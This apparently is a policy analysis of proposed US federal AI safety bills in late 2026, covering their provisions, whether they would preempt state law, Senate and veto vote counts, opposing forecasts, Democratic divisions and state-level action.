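Two more bills appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government stop a dangerous one. None would preempt stronger state laws.

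| Bill | What it would require | State laws | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Model cards, risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Preempts some | Introduced in July | Ripon Advance |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organizations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones | Summary released in November | Hashim and colleagues |
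| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Federal approval before release, with evaluation by independent organizations | Keeps stronger ones | Announced in December | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm to others | Keeps stronger ones | Draft released in December | Hashim and colleagues |
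| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Still under negotiation in October | Still under negotiation in October | Reported in September | Hashim and Irwin |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. A company's staff may otherwise use a dangerous model for months before the public sees it. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to stay in charge of developing them, which would in effect bar the company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI.

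Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until September 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, providing some oversight in the meantime.

The last bill in the table comes from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune's support gave it a better path to the Senate floor than most bills, but it was still far from a deal on October 9, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Until its terms are settled, nobody can say whether it is stronger or weaker than the others.

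A strong federal regulator poses a particular problem for Democrats because Trump's appointees would run it until January 2029. His administration has already fought with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and in September a federal appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. An official who can refuse to license a model could use that power to punish a company over a political quarrel, or could approve every model and enforce nothing. State laws would be a useful backup if federal officials didn't enforce the rules, but they wouldn't help a company that was being punished.

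Preemption may matter less for existing state laws than for future ones. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, but it doesn't require outside audits or permission to release a model. A developer that complied with the SAFE AI Act would be doing most of what SB 53 requires. Congress could therefore combine a demanding federal standard with preemption limited to frontier-model safety, leaving states free to regulate chatbots for children or AI in hiring. Under this compromise, Democrats would give up some future state laws, and the industry would accept tougher rules than it has wanted.

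### Sixty votes and a veto

Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and would have a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A House majority takes 218 votes, so Democrats could lose about 40 of their own members and still pass a bill. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even if all 56 Democrats vote together, they need four Republicans.

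The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote requirement with a simple majority, but this would gain them little on AI while Trump could still veto their bills.

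Four Republican senators might plausibly vote for a bill to regulate AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri has his own AI safety bill, and on November 11 he became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centers, according to Mathis (2026) in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* In September, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to introduce a bill requiring a kill switch, a way to shut down an AI system in an emergency. But a senator with his own bill may not vote for someone else's. Senators said at the time that none of the bills was advancing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

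Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any one senator can block the Senate's usual fast-track process, so this is weak evidence of how the full Senate would vote.

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use these last weeks to push through a bill with preemption. Republican leaders had already tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025 before giving up. But with no more than 53 senators, Republicans need at least seven Democrats to pass most bills. Few Democrats have a reason to help now, because their own party will control the agenda in a month. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the bills to pass in 2026.

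Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The December bills are best read as starting positions for negotiations in 2027.

The new majority's committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts suggested on election night that Democrats would issue a large number of subpoenas. Lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Hearings can make public what a company's tests of its models have found, and that may change which bills can pass, but they can't force a company to run those tests.

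Democrats could also use the annual spending bills, for example to bar the Justice Department from spending money on suing states over their AI laws. Trump could veto such a bill too, but that would shut down part of the government.

### Nothing for two years, or a strong law by spring

Two forecasts from election week are almost opposites. Karl Rove told the insurers' meeting, "Nothing's going to happen at the federal level the next two years." The morning after the election, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act. He expected the bill to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

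Rove spoke before the results were in, so he didn't know that Democrats would get within four votes of 60 in the Senate. Several facts still support him. A divided government has to agree on preemption, the issue that has sunk every attempt so far. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, has said there will be no national framework unless Democrats get serious about preempting state rules for frontier models, while the three newest bills do the opposite. Newton's history of social media also supports Rove, since Congress spent years after the 2016 election debating how to respond to social media but never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the job largely to judges and juries.

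Hashim's case rests on changed incentives. Democrats need only four Republican senators, who may be more willing to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat. Members of Congress should also be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, whose largest network lost its one competitive Senate race. Trump might replace the advisers who led him into the defeat. AI companies might soften their opposition because a Democrat could win the presidency in 2028, and that could make it easier for Trump to sign a bill.

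Maloy, a Utah Republican, has put her name to the strictest of the new bills. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch. In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future. That is a notable change for Brockman, who helped fund Leading the Future. But none of them has agreed to a specific compromise on state laws, and the industry's trade group was still arguing for a single set of rules on November 29.

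The weakest part of Hashim's forecast, as Hashim partly admits, is that Trump will sign the law. In September, Trump called the safety warnings a hoax and then signed a safety accord, so he can change his position quickly. But he gave up nothing by signing the accord, which let the companies regulate themselves. A law that made him share control with Congress would be a much bigger step. Hashim also wants Congress to regulate AI, so his forecast may be somewhat hopeful.

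Congress is also slow. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, took 11 months from introduction to signature, even though it passed the House 409 to 2 and had Melania Trump's support. A law that creates a regulator and settles whether federal law overrides state AI laws would normally take longer, unless a serious AI accident made Congress hurry.

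Both forecasts could easily be wrong. Rove's fails if Congress passes even a modest kill-switch law by late 2028, and Hashim's if a strong law takes until 2028. Congress seems more likely to pass a limited bill on audits, incident reports and emergency shutdown in late 2027 or 2028 than either to pass nothing or to create a licensing system by spring.

### What Democrats disagree about

Democrats won both houses but still have no common plan. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the original FRONTIER Act because of its preemption provisions, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Trahan's revision removed the main objection but lost Obernolte's formal support. That was a reasonable choice for a Democratic House, but the bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and the original version had some Republican support.

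They also disagree about how far regulation should go. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants the government and independent experts to provide "constant oversight" of frontier models. Her framework doesn't discuss preemption. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona is more worried about unemployment and has proposed a public jobs program modeled on the New Deal.

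Congress could adopt some of these ideas together, such as a jobs program and a testing law. But a ban on superintelligence would be hard to combine with a licensing system, which would let developers build very capable models if they can show the models are safe.

It is also undecided which committee would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea because it would take power from their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the December 1 election for Democratic leader to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. A single committee could work faster than several that all claim jurisdiction over AI, but setting one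 up would use some of the months in which Hashim expects a law.

### The states in the meantime

States may act first, as Lau and colleagues expect. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can act without a new AI law, because consumer-protection law already covers companies that mislead customers about a product's safety. The new attorneys general could also defend their states' laws if Trump's task force sued.

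Republican states are acting too. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a state won a case like that, the ruling would affect users everywhere, which supporters of a single national standard want to avoid.

California probably has the most influence of any state, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. It has regulated AI more cautiously than its reputation suggests. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Newsom acted on more technology bills in September 2026 and leaves office in January, so his successor will decide how much further the state goes.

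Luis Rijo, who covers the advertising industry, concluded that the Democratic victory had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws (Rijo 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). That seems right for a ban that sets no federal standard, like the one in 2025. A negotiated preemption law is still possible, and the states could make it more likely. Most state legislatures convene in January and finish by early summer. If several pass different frontier AI laws in that time, AI companies will have a stronger reason to accept a demanding federal law in return for a single set of rules.
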